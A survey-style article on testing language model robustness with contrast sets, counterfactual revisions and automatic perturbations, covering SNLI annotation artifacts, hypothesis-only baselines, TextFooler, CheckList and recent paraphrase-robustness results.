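# Contrast sets and automatic perturbations as tests of language model robustness

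## Two kinds of edit to a test example

A robustness test checks whether a language model's answers stay correct after a small change to the input. Researchers measure how well a model does a task by counting its correct answers on a test set, a collection of questions that each have a known correct answer, called the gold label. Contrast sets and automatic perturbations supplement this count by editing the test questions. Automatic perturbations are edits made by a program, usually ones that should leave the gold label unchanged, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Contrast sets are groups of close variants of a question, mostly written by people, and in most of the variants a small change of meaning gives the question a different gold label.

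Much of the research uses three tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model reads a text, often a film review, and decides whether the writer's opinion is positive or negative. In natural language inference (NLI), it reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In reading comprehension, it reads a passage and answers a question about it.

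### Why a high score can mislead

The examples in a dataset usually come from a single collection process. The dataset's makers shuffle them, train models on most of them and keep the rest as the test set. This guards against memorisation, since the model has never seen the test examples. It doesn't stop a model from relying on patterns that run through the whole dataset, because those are as common in the test set as in the training data.

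The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), with about 550,000 sentence pairs, is the standard case. Its makers showed paid online workers a photo caption, which served as the premise, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. The work is dull, and people find shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified some likely ones in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write a contradiction, a worker could add "no" or "nobody", or say the people in the photo were sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Many captions described dogs, so a worker could also mention a cat instead. To write an entailment, a worker could make the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a neutral sentence, workers often added a purpose that the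 photo could not show. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and a puppy running "to catch a stick".

As a result, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples, although they often appear in contradictions. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) credits this finding to Gururangan and colleagues and adds that it holds for both the training set and the test set. "A cat is asleep on a television" entails "a cat is sleeping", but a model that has learned to treat "cat" as a sign of contradiction will get this example wrong. SNLI's test set has hardly any examples that would catch the mistake.

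How far can such habits carry a model? Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone and hid the premises from it. Without the premise there is no inference to perform. The classifier still got 69% of the SNLI test set right, where always giving the most common label would have got 34%. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% with a much simpler program that looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues also measured how strongly individual words give the label away, using the share of a word's appearances that carry a given label:

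p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

For "Nobody" and contradiction the share was 1.00 over 52 appearances, and for "sleeping" it was 0.88 over 108.

This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that models use it when they can see the premise. To investigate that, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong, then ran three of the leading NLI models of the time on each. The best of the three scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The overall score therefore considerably overstated the model's ability. The model was still plainly using the premise some of the time, or it would have done much worse on the hard part. The gap is only a rough guide to how much the model relied on shortcuts, because some hard examples may be hard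 for other reasons.

The problem is also worse in some datasets than in others. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and on six the hypothesis-only classifier clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. In one of the six, part of its success came from knowledge of the world rather than word habits. It correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient. A model can do this without a premise, and it should have the knowledge to do so.

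A pattern such as the one with "cat" is an annotation artifact, meaning that it predicts the label only because of the way people wrote or selected the examples. Artifacts are one kind of spurious feature. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, take their definition of "spurious" from causal reasoning rather than from statistics, where a feature that predicts the label is a good feature. Roughly, a feature is spurious if it goes with the label in the data but changing it would not change the correct label. For example, a beach in the background helps a program to recognise photographs of seagulls, but replacing the beach with a car park would not change which bird is in the photograph.

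Gururangan and colleagues found that cleaning the data is harder than it sounds, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels. New data may not help either if it comes from a similar process. In the experiments of *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses got 72% of SNLI's evaluation examples right, and 88% of a set written by OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain much the same artifacts as the crowd workers', in a stronger form. SNLI is still in use with its artifacts intact, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

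### One review, edited twice

The alternative is to keep the test examples and change them a little. Take this invented film review, whose gold label is positive:

> A slow, beautiful horror film, and the best thing I saw this year.

Researchers call an original example like this the pivot when they make edited versions from it. Here is one edit:

> A slow, gorgeous horror film, and the finest thing I saw this year.

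The opinion is the same, so a sound model should answer "positive" again. This is a meaning-preserving edit, a change that should leave the gold label as it was; many papers write "semantics-preserving perturbation". Here is another:

> A slow, tedious horror film, and the worst thing I saw this year.

This edit also replaces two words, but the writer now dislikes the film, so a sound model should switch to "negative". This is a label-changing edit, the usual goal of what papers call a "semantics-altering perturbation".

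A model can fail in two opposite ways. It is over-sensitive if its answer changes when nothing relevant to the task has changed, for example if it switches to "negative" when "beautiful" becomes "gorgeous". It is under-sensitive if its answer stays the same when the correct answer has changed, for example if it still outputs "positive" after the review is edited to call the film tedious and the worst of the year. A model that always outputs "positive" is never over-sensitive, but it is about as under-sensitive as a model can be.

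The distinction is older than the name "contrast set". In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) sorted their edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change", and called a model's failure to react to a Should-Change edit over-stability. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) noted that most earlier work on adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) had examined over-sensitivity, and studied undersensitivity instead. The two failures need not occur together. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has separate questions for over-sensitivity and over-stability. In the original experiments, the models' performance dropped noticeably less on the over-sensitivity questions than on the over-stability ones.

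"Meaning-preserving" is a slightly loose name. Suppose the edit turns the horror film into a western:

> A slow, beautiful western, and the best thing I saw this year.

Changing "horror" to "western" alters the review's meaning but not its sentiment, so the gold label is still positive. A model that changed its answer here would be over-sensitive, because over-sensitivity concerns only the meaning that matters to the task. Classifying an edit therefore requires knowing the task. If a reading-comprehension model were given the same review and asked "What kind of film is it?", this edit would change the gold label.

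Each kind of edit has its own metric. For automatic edits, researchers often have a program search through many small changes to an example for one that makes the model answer wrongly. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that the program manages to turn wrong. The edits are meant to preserve the label but may not, and a success is evidence against the model only when the label is preserved.

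For label-changing edits, Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of correctly labelled inputs close to the pivot, most of which have a different label from it. They let experts judge what counts as "close". Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every member right; in the results they report, the members include the pivot. This measure is much stricter than accuracy. If each set holds a positive review and its negative rewrite, a model that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 50% but a contrast consistency of zero.

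Kaushik and colleagues call a related kind of edit a counterfactual revision. An editor receives a document and a target label, and rewrites the document to fit the new label while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one film review, the editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars out of ten to eight, but kept the reference to sports.

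### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

Linguists have long worked with minimally different examples. In phonology, a minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound, such as "let" and "lit". Since the words mean different things, the pair shows that the two vowels count as distinct sounds in English. Gardner and colleagues place their own method in this tradition and cite work by Kenneth Pike from 1946 for the term "minimal pair".

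The idea of changing a word to change the correct answer entered computer testing through a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In it, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Its best-known example is a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase because "it's" too big or too small. People immediately understand that "it" is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second.

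The sentences are paired to defeat tricks, such as guessing that a pronoun refers to the nearest noun or picking up some bias in how the authors phrase their sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any clue that does not depend on the one altered word gives the same answer for both sentences, and so is wrong for one of them. The challenge used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so the nearest-noun rule would score 50% on average, no better than chance. The altered word must also not reveal the answer by itself. Levesque and colleagues reject a pair in which women stop taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant and a program could match the words without reading the sentence.

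The history of the challenge shows the limits of what a test like this can prove. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, one had reached 90.1% on the standard collection. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's original proposers, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning after all. They also found it hard to tell whether a given schema met the rules, for example whether word frequencies alone would reveal the answer. Good schemas were also slow to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour.

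Later researchers built contrastive challenge sets, collections of minimally different examples that each test a particular phenomenon. Gardner and colleagues list several, including sets for machine translation, image captioning and language modelling. Researchers have also used pairs that differ only in gender or race to measure social bias. To make their own contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues instead edit examples from the test set of an existing dataset, so any artifacts in the original example remain in its variants while the correct answer changes.

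### Who should write the edits

Three positions have grown out of this work. The first is that automatic meaning-preserving edits are the practical test. A program can make thousands of them, and if an edit does preserve the meaning, the original gold label still applies, so nobody has to relabel the example.

Others hold that the most important edits are those that change the label, and that people have to write them. Gardner and colleagues argue that a program that could edit an example so that its correct label changes would usually need to be able to do the task already. Kaushik and colleagues also had people write the edits.

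The remaining position is that label-changing edits are needed but people don't have to write them. If a program can produce them with correct labels, most of the work that limited Davis to three schemas an hour disappears. Much then depends on how often the program's labels are correct.

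## The case for automatic edits that keep the meaning

The gold label is usually the part of a test question that takes the most work, because a person has to decide what the right answer is. Edits that keep the meaning reuse the original label, so very large test sets need little extra human work. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) expanded PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 14,200 questions to 204,200 in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. Just over half of the new questions came from paraphrase templates that people had written earlier, but a program can fill each template thousands of times.

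Automatic edits also make the test repeatable. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) builds its edits into an add-on for a widely used benchmarking program. The add-on works in principle on any text benchmark, and researchers can use it to give next year's models the same test. Label-changing edits written by hand are harder to repeat, because two people would seldom write the same ones for the same question.

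Users mistype, forget punctuation and ask for the same thing in many different ways, while benchmark questions are mostly tidy. In one of Ackerman and colleagues' examples, Llama2-chat, an older model from Meta, read a passage and wrongly answered "yes" to the question "Is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" Without the question mark, it correctly answered "no". A fault like this matters whatever its cause, even if we have no theory of which spurious features the model relies on.

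### The main kinds of edit

The earlier horror-film review, "A slow, beautiful horror film, and the best thing I saw this year", can illustrate each kind of edit.

Character noise imitates typing errors. A program might swap two letters, or change "beautiful" to "beautifil", since "u" and "i" are next to each other on the keyboard. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, inserted zero-width characters, which a reader can't see but a model receives as part of its input. For each task and type of edit, they made 200 random variants of each of 200 examples, or 40,000 prompts, which is too many to write by hand.

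Formatting changes alter how a prompt is presented but keep its wording. If the prompt puts "Review:" before the text and "Sentiment:" after it, a program can replace the colons with dashes, capitalize the two labels or add a line break. According to the review of earlier work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a method called FormatSpread varies only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and measures the spread in a model's performance. These edits are the least likely to change the gold label, because a film review's sentiment does not depend on the format of the prompt around it.

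Synonym substitution replaces a word with one that means the same, such as "beautiful" with "gorgeous". Programs often take the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. A substitution can change the meaning of a sentence, because words can be synonyms in one context and not in another. "Slow" can mean "tedious", but the writer of the horror review plainly didn't mean that.

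Back-translation uses a translation program to translate the text into another language and back. The review might return from German as "A slow, beautiful horror film, and the best I have seen this year". Researchers also use the technique to add variety to training data, and *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions it for that use.

The most flexible method is to ask a language model for a paraphrase. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) used the prompt "Rephrase the following sentence while preserving its original meaning". A model can reorder a whole sentence, which a program that only swaps synonyms can't, but it can also drop a condition or add a fact. Researchers therefore filter the paraphrases, usually with another model.

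### Searching for a harmful edit

A program can choose its edits at random, apply a fixed list of them, or search for an edit that makes the model fail. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a well-known program that searches for such edits.

TextFooler first ranks the input's words by their influence on the model's prediction. One way to measure a word's influence is to delete it and see how far the model's confidence falls. In the horror review, "best" would probably rank near the top. TextFooler then finds candidate substitutes for the most influential word using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses have similar numbers.

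TextFooler then filters the substitutes. In the version included in TextAttack, a software library of such attacks, a substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the edited sentence must be close to the original as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. TextFooler tries the substitutes that pass and stops if one changes the tested model's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the model's confidence in its original answer and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

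Jin and colleagues successfully attacked three models, including BERT, then one of the leading language models. They reported that human judges found the edited texts similar in meaning to the originals and still classified them correctly. The filters are programs, though, and later studies found that many edits of this sort change the correct label.

Chan and colleagues compared searched edits with random edits in the same places. They picked positions in a text and, at each one, searched for the replacement token (a word or piece of a word) that most damaged a model's ability to predict the text. They then put random tokens in the positions the search had changed. The searched replacements did more damage in all six models, which were small ones from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Neither kind of replacement preserves meaning, so the comparison shows the effect of searching, not of using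 synonyms.

Testing a model on random edits estimates how often an ordinary slip will cause a wrong answer. A search instead looks for any harmful edit its rules allow, however unlikely a user would be to type it. A model could do well on random edits and badly under a search, and a developer worried about careless users should mostly look at the results for random edits.

### Scoring the answers

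The simplest measure is accuracy after editing, the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly. Another is the share of predictions that stay the same, which needs no gold labels because it compares the model's answers before and after the edit. But it can't reveal under-sensitivity, because a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

For a search, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which as a formula is:

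attack success rate = (correctly answered examples that the search turns wrong) / (correctly answered examples)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a search finds edits that make 630 of those answers wrong. The attack success rate is 630/900, or 70%. The model still answers 270 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so its accuracy after the attack is 27%.

Early attacks had very high success rates. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reported a success rate of more than 90% on every model and dataset it tested, and its attack was more effective than TextFooler while changing fewer words. These results are dated, since the targets were classifiers that predate today's chat models. The paper also acknowledged that some of its proposed substitutes were not synonyms of the original words.

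With random edits, the arithmetic has to allow for improvement as well, as the question about derivatives shows. A common measure, the performance drop rate, handles this badly:

performance drop rate = 1 − (score after editing) / (original score)

Ackerman and colleagues point out that if the score on an example falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the rate is 0.875, but if it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the rate is −7. A few improvements can therefore swamp the average. If the original answer was wrong and some edited versions get the right one, the formula divides by zero. They propose Cohen's h instead, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

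h = 2 arcsin √(score after editing) − 2 arcsin √(original score)

This measure gives a fall and the corresponding rise the same size but opposite signs. Across seven models and three datasets, average accuracy fell by at most four percentage points. The average change per example, ignoring direction, was much larger because many edits helped.

### CheckList

Automatic tests don't have to start from a labelled dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing a model one ability at a time, with software that generates the test cases. A tester picks an ability, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three types of test for it.

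A minimum functionality test is a collection of simple examples with known labels, modelled on unit tests in software. A test for negation might contain a few hundred sentences that follow the pattern "The film was not good", all labelled negative.

An invariance test applies an edit that shouldn't change the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of changing the place names in a text for sentiment analysis. A directional expectation test applies an edit that should move the prediction in a particular direction. If a tester adds "The ending bored me" to a review, the predicted sentiment shouldn't become more positive. The tester can also specify the new label, so CheckList already supports label-changing edits. A person still has to work out what each edit should do, but only once per rule rather than once per example.

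Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text because they check how two outputs relate. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 20 degrees can still test a calculator by checking that it gives the same answer for 160 degrees, since the two sines are equal. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that CheckList likewise checks whether two outputs have the expected relation, not whether either is correct.

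Ribeiro and colleagues tested CheckList with people who build language software. Those who used it wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also found new bugs in it, even though they had already tested it extensively. These results are good evidence that CheckList helps developers, whether or not the bugs came from spurious features.

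### What the tests have found

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six existing NLI models trained on MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied texts. For each example that an NLI model answered correctly, a language model generated five paraphrases of the hypothesis. The researchers kept a paraphrase only if the NLI model under test classified it and the original hypothesis as entailing each other. Two human annotators then checked 100 pairs and found 99% of them equivalent.

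This is a good design because the model classifies the two hypotheses as equivalent before it gives them different labels. On average, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the model's answer in 12.9% of cases on MultiNLI and in 23.7% of cases on other NLI datasets, which the models had not been trained on.

These figures are the share of examples where at least one of five attempts succeeded, not falls in accuracy, as the abstract's term "performance degradations" suggests. If 12.9% of examples have at least one harmful paraphrase, then between 2.6% and 12.9% of the individual paraphrases were harmful. The highest rates, above 50%, came from a dataset of deliberately difficult examples. In its harder parts, the models had answered only about a third of the examples correctly, no better than guessing among three labels, so many of the correct answers that changed were probably lucky.

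Recent language models similarly keep a steady average score when questions are paraphrased, even though their individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with random variation in the models' output switched off. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded those that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning, and human annotators judged that 92–98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing as the original.

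Average accuracy over the different wordings usually stayed within five points of the original and never differed from it by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions varied much more. On one of the factual sets, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result for each question across all wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains cancelled the losses. The grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so some of these changes were only between a wrong answer and no answer.

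Larger models were more consistent. For GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, the most common result across wordings differed from the result for the original wording in only 3% of cases, although in 15% at least one wording produced a different result from the rest. A few faulty paraphrases could account for part of that 15%, since one is enough to create a disagreement. *RoParQ* (2025) also found that larger models are typically more consistent across paraphrases, though still not fully consistent.

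Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording. This is the same all-or-nothing scoring as contrast consistency, except that the right answer never changes within a set. The share was consistently lower than ordinary accuracy, even for the strongest models.

Romanou and colleagues compared several kinds of edit on the same models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, and six models whose weights are public. To check that the edits preserved the gold answer, they had a language model judge samples of every kind, and human experts also labelled samples of the riskier edits. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit kept all the crucial information. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful edit in its group, so a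 typical edit lowered accuracy by less.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Extra symbols or blank space around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits hurt every model by a similar amount, which counts against the idea that making models bigger is enough to solve the problem. Extra symbols and blank space mostly hurt the models with public weights. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its figures may not hold for normal use. For Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing the average fall on the three most harmful word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4.

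The near-zero figures for paraphrase may understate its effect. GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. In Ackerman and colleagues' tests of a larger Llama model, paraphrases changed the results more than typos and capitals did, counting changes in both directions. The effect was largest on PopQA, where people had written the paraphrase templates to be varied. Model-written paraphrases are easy to produce, but they may poorly represent the ways people rephrase things.

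*Brittlebench* also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly in a given wording and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

variance of Y = (variance of the questions' average scores) + (average variance within a question)

A question adds nothing to the second term if the model gets it right in every wording or wrong in every wording, and it adds the most if the model gets it right in half of them. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most of the public models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares depend on the choice of edits, and harsher edits would raise them.

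Rewording may change rankings mainly when models are closely matched, which would explain why two studies got different results. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of edit changed the order of their six public models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased questions and found that their order stayed largely the same. One swap between two closely matched models is enough to count as a change of order, but it barely affects a ranking that runs from very weak models to very strong ones.

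Some papers cite much larger effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and Faghih and colleagues cite swings of up to 76 points from formatting alone. These gaps between extremes can only grow as researchers try more prompts, and they are a poor guide to what a typical user will see.

Rewording doesn't always change overall results, either. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether language models attend first to a living subject or to an object when both need help. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the 285 prompts under strict instructions to keep every relevant fact, and 262 rewrites passed two judges. Across four models, the rate of choosing the living subject showed no statistically reliable change. The paper limits its claim to the rewrites it tested. It also compares overall rates, which can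 stay steady even when many individual answers change, as Faghih and colleagues' results show.

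## The case for human-written edits that change the label

Two papers make most of the case for editing examples by hand so that the correct answer changes. Kaushik and colleagues (2019) mainly wanted better training data. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for building tests. Both groups edited the same film reviews, so their quite different methods can be compared.

### What makes a feature spurious

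If most reviews containing "horror" are negative, a purely statistical account of learning gives no reason to treat the word differently from "awful". Kaushik and colleagues use causation to distinguish them. They call an association spurious when it comes from confounding, where a third factor influences both the feature and the label, and neither influences the other. Suppose that producers with little money make many horror films and many bad films. Reviews of horror films will then be negative more often than other reviews. But changing "horror" to "western" in a negative review doesn't change its label, while changing "awful" to "excellent" may.

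The 2019 paper borrows this idea without the mathematics. A year later, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, conceded that the earlier work drew only loosely on causal thinking, and offered a simple model of it. Let z be the common cause, x₁ the feature that matters, x₂ the spurious feature and y the label, all of them numbers:

x₁ = b·z + noise

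x₂ = c·z + noise

y = a·x₁ + noise

A linear model trained on plenty of data, with both features measured exactly, gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero, so confounding alone doesn't make a model rely on x₂. The model starts to rely on x₂ once x₁ is measured with error. If a, b and c are 1, and z and each noise term have a variance of 1, then adding measurement error with a variance of 1 to x₁ changes the two weights from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. The spurious feature becomes useful because it carries some information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the error hides.

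Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data understands a film review imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to that of measurement error. The analysis is speculative, as they acknowledge, but it gives a plausible reason why a model would use the word "horror" when the review also states an opinion. The word is easy to spot, while working out the opinion may take the whole review.

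The same paper gives two causal readings of an edited review. In one, the text causes the label, because a reader judges the text and then picks the label. In the other, the reviewer's opinion causes the text, and the editor has to write the review that the same person would have written had they held the opposite opinion and nothing else changed. On both readings, a good revision breaks the link between the label and the spurious feature.

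In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) count every association between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews, because "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. By Kaushik's test, however, "amazing" is a legitimate feature, since replacing it can change the label. The stricter view makes sense for testing whether a model understands language, but the word is useful evidence for a company that only wants its reviews sorted, as *Competency Problems* accepts.

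### How the crowd workers revised the data

Kaushik and colleagues told their editors to make each text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. The last instruction keeps the spurious features in place. For example, an editor turning a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to remove the word "horror".

Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror", and 70 of them are negative. Editors then revise each review to reverse its label but leave the word in place, so it appears in 70 positive revisions and 30 negative ones. Across the originals and revisions, the word appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. The same happens to any other word the editors leave alone, and they don't need to know beforehand which words are a problem.

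Kaushik and colleagues hired their editors through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 jobs with an approval rate above 97%. The reviews came from IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews. The researchers excluded the longest 20% to keep the editing manageable, sampled 2,500 of the remaining training reviews, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two workers.

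They then read the revisions themselves over four weeks. They rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed, and dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable revision. That left 2,440 originals, each with one revision picked at random: 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Revising a review took about five minutes and paid $0.65, or $7.80 an hour, a little above the US federal minimum wage. The whole study cost $10,778.

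That total includes a second dataset, made from SNLI's sentence pairs. Workers rewrote each hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels while keeping the premise the same. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis the same. Each original pair thus produced four revised pairs. Three other workers checked every new label, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The researchers discarded about 9% of the data and kept 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for tuning and 1,600 for testing.

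The workers found many ways to change a label besides replacing good words with bad ones. One review called the hidden world of Atlantis fantastic, and its editor wrote that it was "supposed to be fantastic". Another editor made a compliment sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and adding "who are they kidding?" Some of the SNLI edits remove information. In one premise, a girl had a tennis ball in her left pocket, which entails the hypothesis that she has a tennis ball in her pocket. The editor deleted the pocket from the premise. She still has the ball, but it could be anywhere, so the label becomes neutral.

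Two editors working on the same review usually changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured agreement as the number of positions that both editors changed, divided by the number that at least one changed. It averaged 25.5%, and fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A long review has many sentences that express the opinion, and each can be reversed in many ways. A revision therefore shows only one way to change the label, and some of the words it leaves unchanged are also relevant.

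The edited words seem to express most of the opinion. In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues put random words in place of those that editors had changed, then retrained a simple classifier. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb film reviews and by 29 on Yelp business reviews. When they replaced all the other words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp, so the unedited words had helped the classifier only with film reviews. BERT showed a weaker version of this pattern, losing 31.4 points on Yelp without the edited words and 13.6 without the unedited ones.

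### What happened to the models of 2019

The main sentiment results come from models that Kaushik and colleagues trained on different mixtures of original and revised reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of them. A Bi-LSTM is a neural network, common before BERT, that reads text in both directions. Always guessing the same label would score 50%.

| Model (2019) | Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
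|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 1,707 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | 1,707 revisions | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | Both | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| BERT | 1,707 originals | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT | 1,707 revisions | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| BERT | Both | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| BERT | 19,000 originals | 93.2 | 88.3 |

(Kaushik and colleagues' introduction gives 81.7% for the Bi-LSTM trained on both, instead of 81.5%.)

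The Bi-LSTM trained on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the revisions. Training on the revisions alone produced the opposite failure. This makes sense because the revisions reverse the association between words like "horror" and sentiment, and a model that learns the reversed association will do badly on ordinary reviews. Combining the two sets removes the association. The improvement from combining them isn't explained by the amount of data, because a Bi-LSTM trained on 3,400 originals, as many reviews as in the combined set, scored only 59.6% on the revisions.

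Kaushik and colleagues also examined which words a simple linear classifier weighted heavily. When trained on the original reviews, it treated "romantic", "my" and "has" as signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative one. On the combined data, those words were no longer predictive. The researchers also trained models on the original reviews with the edited passages removed. The remaining text was compatible with either label, but two simple classifiers and the Bi-LSTM still scored between 57.8% and 60.2% on intact reviews, so the remaining words do predict the label, but only slightly.

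BERT lost about five points on the revised reviews, while the Bi-LSTM lost nearly 24. BERT had learned from a huge amount of other text before it was trained on film reviews, and Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the spurious patterns may not have held in that text. BERT's smaller loss limits how far the Bi-LSTM result generalises, because on sentiment the better model of 2019 already depended much less on the words that editors leave alone.

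BERT did far worse on natural language inference. After training on the full SNLI dataset of about 500,000 pairs, it scored 90.4% on the original test pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. With 1,670 training pairs, its accuracy on revised premises was 39.7%, not far above the one-third expected from guessing. Revised premises were probably harder because the hypothesis keeps all its artifacts while the correct label changes.

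The clearest example is a hypothesis-only model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on all of SNLI. It got 69% of the original pairs right, the same score as the hypothesis-only classifier of Poliak and colleagues, but only 15.4% of the pairs with revised premises, less than half of what guessing would achieve. Revising the premise changes the label but not the hypothesis, so the model gives the same answer as before, and every answer that was right is now wrong. In the 31% of cases where the answer was wrong, it now matches one of the two new labels. The expected score is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%, almost exactly the reported score.

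When the training data includes both kinds of revision, the same hypothesis appears with three different labels, so the hypothesis alone is a poor predictor of the label. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 60.2% on the original test pairs. It scored 44.0% when trained on the same number of pairs with revisions included, and 32.4%, no better than guessing, when trained on revisions alone.

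These results all come from tests built from the same datasets as the training data. Kaushik and colleagues also reported gains on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, though *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines the conditions under which training on such data works.

### The region around one test example

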